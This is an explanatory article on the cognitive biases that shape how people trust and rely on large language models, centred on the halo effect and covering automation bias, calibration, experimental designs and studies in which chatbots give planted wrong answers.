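# Cognitive biases in how people judge and use large language models, with attention to the halo effect

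## The halo effect, overtrust and related terms

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Some of their answers are wrong, and people often accept them anyway. One proposed reason is the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one quality leads people to rate another quality more highly than the evidence warrants.

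Suppose a chatbot corrects a student's essay well. The next day she asks it how much of a medicine she can take at once. The right answer is 400 milligrams, but the chatbot replies 800, in clear and friendly prose, and she takes 800. If the good corrections made the dose more believable to her, that may be the halo effect. But she may also have believed the reply because it read smoothly, because it came from a computer, or because she already had 800 in mind. Psychologists have separate names for these causes, which would lead to different behaviour if some detail of the story changed.

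The phrase "halo effect in large language models" can refer to people's bias when they judge a model, as in the student's case, or to a model's own bias when it judges something else. *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026), for instance, examines how models that can read images value the same cheap necklace in different settings. People's bias is the main subject here, and models' own halo effect matters mostly where researchers use models as judges.

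### Where the term comes from

The term "halo effect" goes back to Thorndike (1920), an American psychologist who studied the ratings that army officers received from their superiors. The army's rating plan asked for separate scores for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, and told raters to judge each one independently. One conscientious flight commander rated 137 aviation cadets. His scores for intelligence correlated .51 with those for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect one.) The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports another figure from the same research, an average correlation of .67 between general ability as an officer and the much narrower skill of flying.

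Thorndike thought correlations of this kind were too high and too even. If raters had judged the four qualities separately, some pairs should have been closely linked and others hardly at all. He concluded that raters formed a general opinion of the man and let it influence every score, so that each rating carried "a halo belonging to the individual" as a whole.

Correlations between ratings cannot prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, raised that objection to decades of earlier work and ran an experiment to address it. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute videotaped interview with a psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and the rest saw him play a cold one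 who set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating.

Most students who saw the warm version found the instructor's appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. The instructor might have smiled more in the warm version, so the experimenters showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. The silent tapes could not show whether he had softened his accent in the warm version, so the result for the accent is a little less secure than the other two.

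Nisbett and Wilson distinguished two forms of the halo effect. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill in something they do not know. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgement of something they have enough information to assess for themselves, as the students had with the instructor's face. A student who knows nothing about medicines can show only the weak form when she believes the chatbot's figure of 800 milligrams. A pharmacist who knew the drug but still found the figure plausible because the chatbot had edited her essay so well would show the strong form.

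They also defined the halo effect more narrowly than is common today, as the influence of an overall evaluation of a person on judgements of that person's separate attributes. They described an earlier experiment in which male students graded an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it. They said this was not precisely a halo study, because the experimenters had varied a single attribute and measured the judgement of a piece of work. Research on chatbots usually resembles the essay experiment, in that researchers vary one feature, such as friendliness, and ask people to judge an answer.

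The students in the 1977 experiment did not notice the halo effect in their own ratings. When the experimenters asked 34 of them whether liking the teacher had affected their ratings, most said that it had not. Another 56 were asked whether their ratings had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold teacher reported that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They had reversed cause and effect, since the experimenters had manipulated how much the students liked him. The experimenters allow that these students might be partly right, if the man's looks and accent were unattractive to begin with. A chatbot user's own account of why she believed an answer is therefore weak evidence about whether a halo influenced her.

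### Related biases

The *horn effect* is the reverse of the halo effect: one bad quality makes people judge the others too harshly. If the chatbot had done badly on the student's essay, the horn effect would lead her to doubt its next answer about a dose even when that answer was right. The ratings of the Belgian instructor may reflect a halo effect, a horn effect or both, since no group saw him behave neutrally.

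*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the usual formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, as the student does when she takes 800 milligrams without reading the leaflet. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not point it out. The student would make one if the reply left out a dangerous interaction with another drug she takes and she looked no further. In this explanation the essay is irrelevant, and a user who had never used the chatbot before would make the same mistakes.

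Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in a setting close to the example, some years before today's chatbots. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list contained one clearly unsafe medicine. The software sometimes gave correct alerts, sometimes gave none, and sometimes warned against a safe medicine but not the unsafe one.

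| Alerts from the software | Unsafe medicine missed (omission) | Safe medicine withheld (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The experimenters had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference in the system. The halo effect isn't needed to explain the students' errors, because the software had no personality and had not helped them before. Being told that the alerts were highly accurate also gave the students some reason to defer to them. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on consultations about infectious diseases, predicted that doctors who take advice from LLMs would make both kinds of error.

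A related term is *automation complacency*. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The term would fit the student better if the chatbot had correctly answered her last fifty questions about medicines. A halo between skills is only in question when the chatbot's record is at a different task, such as editing.

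The *fluency heuristic* is the habit of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, cite older experiments in which people judged statements more truthful in an easy-to-read font than in a harder one, and rhyming sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones with the same meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to chatbots, whose polished language makes their answers seem more credible. Under this heuristic, the student would be more suspicious of the same 800 milligrams in a clumsy, misspelt reply, whatever had happened with the essay. A fluency effect also counts as a halo effect in the broad sense, because polish and accuracy are separate qualities, but its proposed mechanism is ease of reading rather than a good opinion of the source.

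*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. An anchored student might distrust the reply, try to correct it with her own guess, and settle on 600. Her error would depend on the size of the number in the reply, and she could make it even if she thought poorly of the chatbot.

With *confirmation bias*, people give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe and too little to evidence against it. If this bias is at work, the student accepts 800 because she expected something like 800, and she would have argued with a reply of 400. The chatbot's good work on the essay again doesn't affect her judgment.

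*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to take advice from an algorithm even when the advice is at least as good as the alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists it among the reasons people give up on useful systems. An averse student would avoid harm this time by ignoring the reply, but she would also ignore a correct one.

*Anthropomorphism* means treating something that is not a person as if it were one. Jaidka and Cai describe a long-standing theory that people apply social rules to computers that behave like humans, and so read politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence. If the student thinks of the chatbot as a helpful tutor, she may assume that it would warn her when a question fell outside its knowledge, as a conscientious tutor would. Anthropomorphism can lead to a halo effect because it gives the chatbot a character, and a good opinion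 of that character can spread to its answers. This account predicts that people will accept the wrong dose more often from a chatty persona than from a plain search box that returns the same sentence.

### Trust and reliance

All these biases can lead to the same action, so the action alone does not show what the person believed. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on machines such as autopilots and navigation systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances, including workload, the time available, confidence in doing the job unaided and the effort of using the system. The student might rely on the chatbot without much trust because the pharmacy is shut, or trust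 it and still ring a doctor because the stakes are high.

Writers define trust differently. Jaidka and Cai define trust in a chatbot as willingness to act on its answers without checking them, which is closer to behaviour than a belief about accuracy is. They still distinguish willingness from actual use, and cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds reported using AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it. Those figures imply that at least one respondent in six used AI regularly but was unwilling to trust it.

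High trust is an error only when it exceeds the system's reliability. Suppose the chatbot answers 95 of every 100 questions about doses correctly, and the student expects that accuracy. Her trust is high and accurate, and the wrong answer she accepted was one of the five. If the chatbot is right only 60 times in 100 and she still expects 95, she *overtrusts* it. *Calibration* is the match between expected and actual reliability. It can't be judged from a single accepted answer, because that requires measuring both what the person expects and how the system performs on the same sort of question.

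*Overreliance* is easier to observe, because it means acting on wrong output. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Underreliance* means rejecting correct output. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Agreeing often with a good system is not enough, because a user who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has shown no ability to identify the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that definitions were still fragmented. Two studies that both report overreliance may therefore have measured different things.

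Lee and See call trust *functionally specific* when it follows the abilities of a system's separate parts. When specificity is low, a person has a single level of trust for the whole system, which closely resembles the halo effect. If the student applies one opinion of the chatbot to both essays and drug doses, a good correction to her essay also raises her trust in its answers about medicines. That is a mistake to the extent that skill at editing essays is poor evidence of knowledge about medicines.

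## How to tell a halo from a reasonable inference

If the chatbots that edit essays best also tend to know the most about medicines, a student should trust a chatbot's drug doses a little more after it edits an essay well. A halo effect is only the increase in trust beyond that, so researchers who want to measure one have to find out how strongly the two skills are linked.

People's opinions of a chatbot can't show on their own whether a halo shaped them. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, gave a questionnaire they had written on trust in LLMs to 1,000 people in the United States. It measures an emotional side of trust, which they call closeness, and a more reasoned side, which they call reliance. Among respondents who had used LLMs, the two correlated at .77 in an early version of the scale. That correlation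 could come from a halo, if people who feel close to a chatbot come to think it more competent, or from good experience, if people grow fond of a chatbot that has given them reliable answers.

Ratings can correlate even when neither judgement affects the other. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty, muscular men and a drama student who likes witty, lean ones. If heartiness tends to go with muscle and wit with leanness, each student will rate his favourites highly on both personality and looks, though their favourites are different men. Similarly, one chatbot user might like a blunt tone and the short answers that usually come with it, while another prefers a chatty tone and long explanations.

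### True and illusory halo

Psychologists who study exam marking and employee appraisal call the real correlation between qualities *true halo* and the correlation that raters add *illusory halo*. The names are confusing because true halo is not an error. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) quotes the standard statement of the problem from *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993), which is that unless the qualities are unrelated, the correlation between two ratings combines the true correlation with the effects of the rater's distortions, mistakes and habits.

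Tallarigo's *Rating Delay* (1988) reports a way to measure true halo and halo error separately. True halo, as Cooper defined it in a 1981 review, is the average correlation among the true scores. *Halo error* is the observed correlation minus the true one. Suppose people's ratings of chatbots for editing and for medical knowledge correlate .65. If the chatbots' real scores on the two skills correlate .40, the halo error is .25. If the real scores also correlate .65, the halo error is zero.

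True scores are hard to get. In the method Tallarigo describes, experts decided in advance how well each worker should perform, scriptwriters and actors turned those decisions into videotapes, and experts then rated the tapes. The average expert rating served as the true score. Critics objected that experts might share the biases of ordinary raters. A chatbot's accuracy is easier to establish because researchers can check its answers against a key, but no key exists for qualities such as helpfulness.

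A large part of the correlation between ratings of different qualities can be real. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies of job ratings. After allowing for halo error and three other sources of measurement error, they still found a general factor, meaning that workers who were good at one part of a job tended to be good at the others.

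Halo error can also be negative, meaning that the observed correlations are lower than the true ones. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) note in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* that several studies had found this. One possible reason is careless or inconsistent rating, since random noise weakens correlations and can hide a halo.

Researchers disagree about when illusory halo appears. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. The viewers' ratings changed little from set to set, and the viewers overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. If so, chatbot users would be most at risk when judging two skills that have little to do with each other. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found instead that a general impression influenced ratings about equally whether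 the true correlations were high or low.

Highly correlated ratings are not necessarily inaccurate. Tallarigo describes an experiment by Murphy and Balzer in which raters who waited a day gave more strongly correlated scores than those who rated at once, and were also more accurate on two standard measures. Cooper had suggested that such results occur because some raters have sound ideas about which qualities go together, and these ideas help them when memory fails. For the same reason, analysts can't simply subtract each rater's overall opinion from the separate scores, as Landy and colleagues had proposed. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* objects that the subtraction removes real differences as well as error. If a chatbot is good at everything, for example, subtracting raters' high overall opinion of it would hide some of its real quality.

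### What a single answer can justify

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much trust should carry over from one task to another. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or patchy. A strong system answers 90% of questions correctly on both task A and task B, while a patchy one answers 45% correctly on A and 40% on B. Before seeing any answers, a user should expect the chatbot to be right on task B 65% of the time, the average of 90% and 40%.

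She then sees one correct answer on task A. A strong system is twice as likely as a patchy one to produce it, so the chance that hers is strong rises from one half to two thirds:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.45) = 0.67

Her expectation for task B should now be two thirds of 90% plus one third of 40%, or about 73%. If the answer on task A is wrong, the chance that she has a strong system falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.55), or about 15%, and her expectation for task B should fall to about 48%.

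| What the user has seen on task A | Chance that the system is strong | Warranted expectation for task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 65% |
| One correct answer | 67% | 73% |
| Three correct answers | 89% | 84% |
| One wrong answer | 15% | 48% |

A user who raises her estimate from 65% to 85% after one correct answer has raised it 20 points when the evidence supports about eight. The other 12 points are the halo effect. She gave one correct answer the weight of slightly more than three.

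One wrong answer justifies a fall of 17 points, about twice the rise that a correct answer justifies, because failure is rarer here. Across the two kinds of system, task A goes right 67.5% of the time and wrong 32.5%. The possible rise and the possible fall, each multiplied by its probability, must be equal. Otherwise the user could predict which way her trust would move on average, and she should have adjusted it already. If most systems failed at task A, a success would be more informative than a failure. A user who loses much of her trust after one mistake may therefore be rational, and her reaction shows a horn effect only if her trust falls below 48%.

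How much carry-over is warranted also depends on how well task A separates the two kinds of system. If patchy systems also scored 90% on A, both kinds would be equally likely to answer correctly, so neither a right nor a wrong answer would justify any carry-over. Essay editing may be close to this case. If nearly every chatbot can correct grammar, a student learns little about a chatbot's medical knowledge when it corrects hers.

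The bias is harder to diagnose when a user has false beliefs about how skills are related. Tallarigo calls a rater's beliefs about which qualities go together an *implicit covariance theory*. Suppose the user wrongly thinks that patchy systems get only 10% of task A right. One correct answer would then make her 90% sure that she has a strong system, and she would be right, given that belief, to expect 85% on task B. Her trust is still 12 points too high, so it counts as a halo in the sense of a judgement that goes beyond the evidence, but accurate figures about other systems should correct it. They would not help a user who already knew them and was swayed by a good impression. An experiment can distinguish the two users by telling participants how the skills are related or by asking what they believe about it.

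### Three designs

Experimenters can vary a chatbot's manner while keeping its answers identical. Any difference in how much people trust the answers must come from the manner, just as the Belgian instructor's warmth changed students' ratings of his looks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used this design with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent and win or lose points, or look the answer up later for no points. Two agents gave the same replies, except that one began half of them with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

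The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by less than 2%. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the 50 players by how much the greetings had changed their view of the agent, and found that changes in perceived competence correlated .96 with changes in reliance. The small average effect on reliance is better evidence about cause than this correlation, because the experimenters controlled the greetings but not which players came to see the agent as competent. Players who relied on it more for some other reason may have rated it more highly afterwards.

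People can be clearly influenced by a chatbot's manner without being irrational. Outside the laboratory, a polished reply may be a sign of a better system, and participants don't know that the experimenter has broken that connection. The experiment shows that manner changed their judgement, but to show that this was a mistake, researchers need either data on how manner and accuracy are related in the chatbots people normally use, or participants who know that the manner carries no information.

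A halo between skills calls for a different experiment, in which people see a chatbot do well or badly at one task and then estimate its accuracy at another. The chatbot's tone stays the same, so friendliness can't explain a difference in the estimates. Researchers can compare these estimates with the Bayesian calculation if they have tested a range of systems on both tasks. Without those test results, they can show that trust spread from editing to medicine, but not whether it spread too far. They also need to record each participant's expectation before the first task, or include a group that doesn't see that task, because otherwise a high estimate might only mean that people already thought well of chatbots.

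The oldest approach is to collect ratings of several qualities and compare the correlations between them with the true correlations. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) used scores from separate raters as a practical substitute for true scores. They had 2,000 school essays marked for development of ideas, organisation, voice and conventions such as grammar. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a single trait, so no rater's opinion of an essay's grammar could affect their score for its ideas. A fifth group scored all four traits.

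| Pair of traits | Correlation, different raters for each trait | Correlation, same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation was higher when the same people scored all four traits, by between .12 and .17. An increase this uniform is consistent with a general impression that affects all the scores alike. But most of each correlation remained when different people scored each trait, so a researcher who saw only the right-hand column would have greatly overestimated the bias. Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and more of those who scored all four traits were 60 or older. Raters agreed with each other about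 equally often across the groups, though, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation.

Separate raters do not remove every halo. Eckes and Jin point out that the same feature of a performance can sway all of them in the same direction. Neat handwriting might sway everyone who grades an essay. Fluent prose is the obvious candidate with a chatbot, since all the raters read the same sentences.

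*A mixture Rasch facets model for rater’s illusory halo effects* (Jin and Chiu, 2022) offers a statistical method that needs no special groups of raters. It relies on some criteria being harder to score well on than others. If essays usually get lower marks for grammar than for structure, a careful rater's marks will show the gap, while a rater influenced by the halo effect will mark as if the two were equally hard. The model estimates which kind each rater is, and in simulations it classified over 99% of them correctly.

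Eckes and Jin applied the model to a German language exam with trained raters. It flagged three of the 12 raters in one set of essays, though it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without halos. From this, they argue that Murphy and colleagues were too pessimistic in 1993 in judging it impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings. That seems right for a halo that affects a few raters. If it affected all of them, the criteria would look equally hard and the similar marks would be classed as true halo.

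Eckes and Jin also list three causes of similar ratings: a general impression, one striking feature that dominates the rest, and a failure to understand how the criteria differ. People who rate a chatbot for "accuracy", "quality" and "helpfulness" may take the words to mean much the same thing. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by comparing correlations, so the designs that vary manner or performance give firmer evidence about what produced a halo.

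### Outcome measures

*Stated trust* is what people report on a questionnaire. It is easy to collect, but small choices of wording can affect the answers. De Duro and colleagues tried the item "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", and the answers followed an unusual pattern, perhaps because some respondents reacted only to the opening words. Asking about frequency, such as how many of the next 20 answers will be correct, is more useful for detecting a halo because researchers can compare the reply with the system's real accuracy.

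*Agreement with wrong answers* is the share of planted errors that people accept. It measures overreliance directly, but it also counts people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

Measuring *switching after advice* deals with that problem because people answer both before and after they see the chatbot's reply. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected a first answer in this way. They describe two measures that include only cases where either the person's first answer or the system's advice is right and the other is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong adopt correct advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. Both leave out a student who changes a wrong guess of 600 milligrams to the chatbot's wrong answer of 800, even though the chatbot influenced her.

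For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far people move with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If the student first guesses 500 milligrams, reads 800 and settles on 650, the weight is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when her first guess equals the advice, and unstable when the two are very close. A high weight can be reasonable. If her guesses were as accurate as the chatbot's and their errors tended to be unrelated, averaging the two answers would be sensible.

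*Checking behaviour* covers whether people open a source, consult a reference or redo a calculation, and how long they spend doing so. It can reveal excessive trust before the chatbot has made any mistake. But people also skip checks because they are busy or the stakes are low, so a lack of checking is weak evidence of a halo unless time pressure and stakes are the same in every group.

Researchers need to measure agreement with correct answers as well as wrong ones, whichever measure they choose. The invented results below show why. People accept twice as many wrong answers from each friendly version as from a neutral chatbot.

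| Version of the chatbot | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Misjudged answers per 100, if the chatbot is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 20% | 38 |
| Friendly, users more willing to agree | 80% | 40% | 22 |
| Friendly, users worse at telling right from wrong | 60% | 40% | 40 |

In the middle row, friendliness has made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. They still accept correct answers 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so their *discrimination*, the ability to tell the two apart, is unchanged. Because this chatbot is usually right, they make fewer mistakes overall. With a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time, the same change would raise their mistakes from 28 to 32 in every 100. In the bottom row, their discrimination has halved, and they accept no more correct answers than they did without the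 friendliness. An experiment that used only planted errors would produce identical results for the two friendly versions.

A halo should produce something like the middle row, because a better opinion of the chatbot should make all its answers more believable. The bottom row looks more like the result of less careful reading. Most published measures can't separate the two patterns on their own. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, which depends both on how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and on how willing they are to agree. Eight reported simple agreement, which ignores whether the advice was correct.

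### A specimen experiment

A good test of whether friendliness creates a halo might randomly assign 1,200 adults to a friendly, a neutral or a curt chatbot. The neutral group lets the researchers tell a halo from a horn effect. Each participant answers 20 multiple-choice health questions, reads the chatbot's reply to each, and keeps or changes their own answer. Twelve replies are correct and eight contain planted errors. Participants can open a reference page with one click, and the software records who does. At the end, they estimate how many of the next 20 questions the chatbot would get right, and the researchers then tell them which replies were false.

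The researchers should preregister the experiment by publishing their predictions, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis before they collect data. Otherwise they could try several of the measures above and report the one that happened to support a halo. The main outcome could be the share of planted errors that each person accepts, reported alongside the share of correct replies they accept.

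For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula for sample size is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets the power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a small difference of 0.2, the formula gives 392, or about 400 people per group, and halving d would quadruple that number. If the share of errors people accepted had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference of 0.2 would be five points. The number rises from 392 to about 475 per group if the researchers treat friendly against neutral and curt against neutral as two main tests and tighten the threshold for each.

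Many experiments are smaller. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, has 80% power only for differences of about 0.32 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a small halo.

Telling an LLM to "be warm" and letting it write the replies is the most likely way to spoil the experiment, because the instruction may also change the content by making the replies longer, vaguer or more confident. It's safer to write the 20 answers first, then add friendly or curt sentences of equal length around them, with neutral filler for the middle group. A separate set of people should rate the bare answers for clarity and confidence, much as the students who watched the silent tapes rated the instructor's looks.

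Participants may also guess the aim of the study. Someone who notices the cheerful tone could decide that the researchers expect her to be fooled, and become more suspicious than she would be at home. Showing each person only one version makes the tone less noticeable, and a question at the end about the purpose of the study identifies those who guessed. Asking participants whether the tone influenced them is much less useful, because the students in 1977 were so bad at judging this kind of influence on themselves.

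The basic experiment leaves open whether participants were wrong to treat friendliness as a sign of accuracy. A follow-up could tell half of them that the chatbot's tone was chosen at random and has no connection to its answers. If friendliness still raised their estimates of its accuracy, the increase would not be a reasonable inference. Because this information would draw attention to the tone, the follow-up would also need a neutral-tone group that was told the same thing. To test for the strong form of the halo, it could show participants a passage containing the correct answer for some questions, so that they had enough information to judge the reply themselves.

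## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

When researchers plant errors in a chatbot's answers, they choose how often it is wrong, so the share of errors that people accept doesn't show how often they would be misled in everyday use. Suppose people accept 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If it is wrong half the time, they will accept wrong answers to 40 questions in every 100, but if it is wrong 5% of the time, they will accept only four. This assumes that they accept the same share of errors in both cases, but they may check a usually accurate chatbot less, or grow suspicious of one that keeps making mistakes.

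Hardly any of these experiments vary the chatbot's manner or its record on another task, so they can't show that the halo effect made people follow the wrong advice.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people in a University of Pennsylvania laboratory seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

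A third of the participants worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when the advice was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

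People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles where they never consulted it.

The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted errors were the same wrong answers that come to mind unaided. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles. If the whole fall came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, the advice cost them a correct answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations:

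14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27

They followed the wrong advice in about 80% of consultations, so they would probably have been wrong anyway in roughly two thirds of those cases.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour *cognitive surrender*, a tendency to hand over judgement, effort and responsibility to an AI. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. They build on the theory that divides thinking into a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and treat AI as a System 3 outside the brain. In cognitive surrender, a person adopts System 3's answer as her own without using System 2 to examine it.

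The evidence for surrender in this sense is weaker than the evidence for overreliance. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and looked at cases in which people consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. They classed following that answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and replacing it with the right one as offloading (19.7%). But a person could work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrive at 10 cents, find that the chatbot agrees, and be classed as surrendering even though she had not stopped thinking. Someone with good reason to expect the chatbot to be right would also count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the system is better at the task than the person.

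People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. Either a halo effect or good past experience with chatbots could explain this. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their trust scores. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, which suggests that some people followed it because they couldn't see the mistake.

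Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In a second experiment, with 485 people, the rate was 72.3% with a 30-second limit per puzzle and 74.6% without one. Money and feedback mattered more in a third experiment, with 450 people, in which one group earned 20 cents and entry to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

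| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People who received payment and feedback became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, which suggests that lack of effort had caused some of the original errors. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have followed less advice of both kinds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. This group still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

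### Saying "I don't know"

People who doubt a chatbot's answer and have none of their own can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when a chatbot is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

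In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Studies 2 to 4 added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3 people chose whether to consult the chatbot, while in Study 4 its advice appeared automatically.

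| Study | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Using the chatbot therefore eliminated about two thirds of the correct answers people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with wrong ones. Unlike in the puzzle experiments, most of the chatbot's errors were not the obvious wrong answer.

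Payment helped a little in Study 2, where people with money at stake consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 in the unpaid group, and answered correctly more often. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it, even when declining would have paid better. At the rates in Study 3, a paid participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about three cents without it.

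Participants' confidence helps explain why the threat of losing money did not have a larger effect. In Study 2, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The unpaid groups averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and the paid groups averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving if it was more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who was 73.5% sure should have given it. Because these participants overtrusted the chatbot and expected to be right, the penalty gave them little reason to withhold answers.

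Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know at the time, and participants had little way of knowing that the chatbot would get these questions wrong. The researchers also tried leading models such as GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to good answers from a chatbot would have had some reason to expect another. The fall in accuracy shows how much harm deference can do on questions that a chatbot gets wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with a mostly accurate chatbot. They also leave open whether people trusted the AI, were swayed by its fluency or found it easier to commit to an answer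 once they had one in front of them.

### Checking the source

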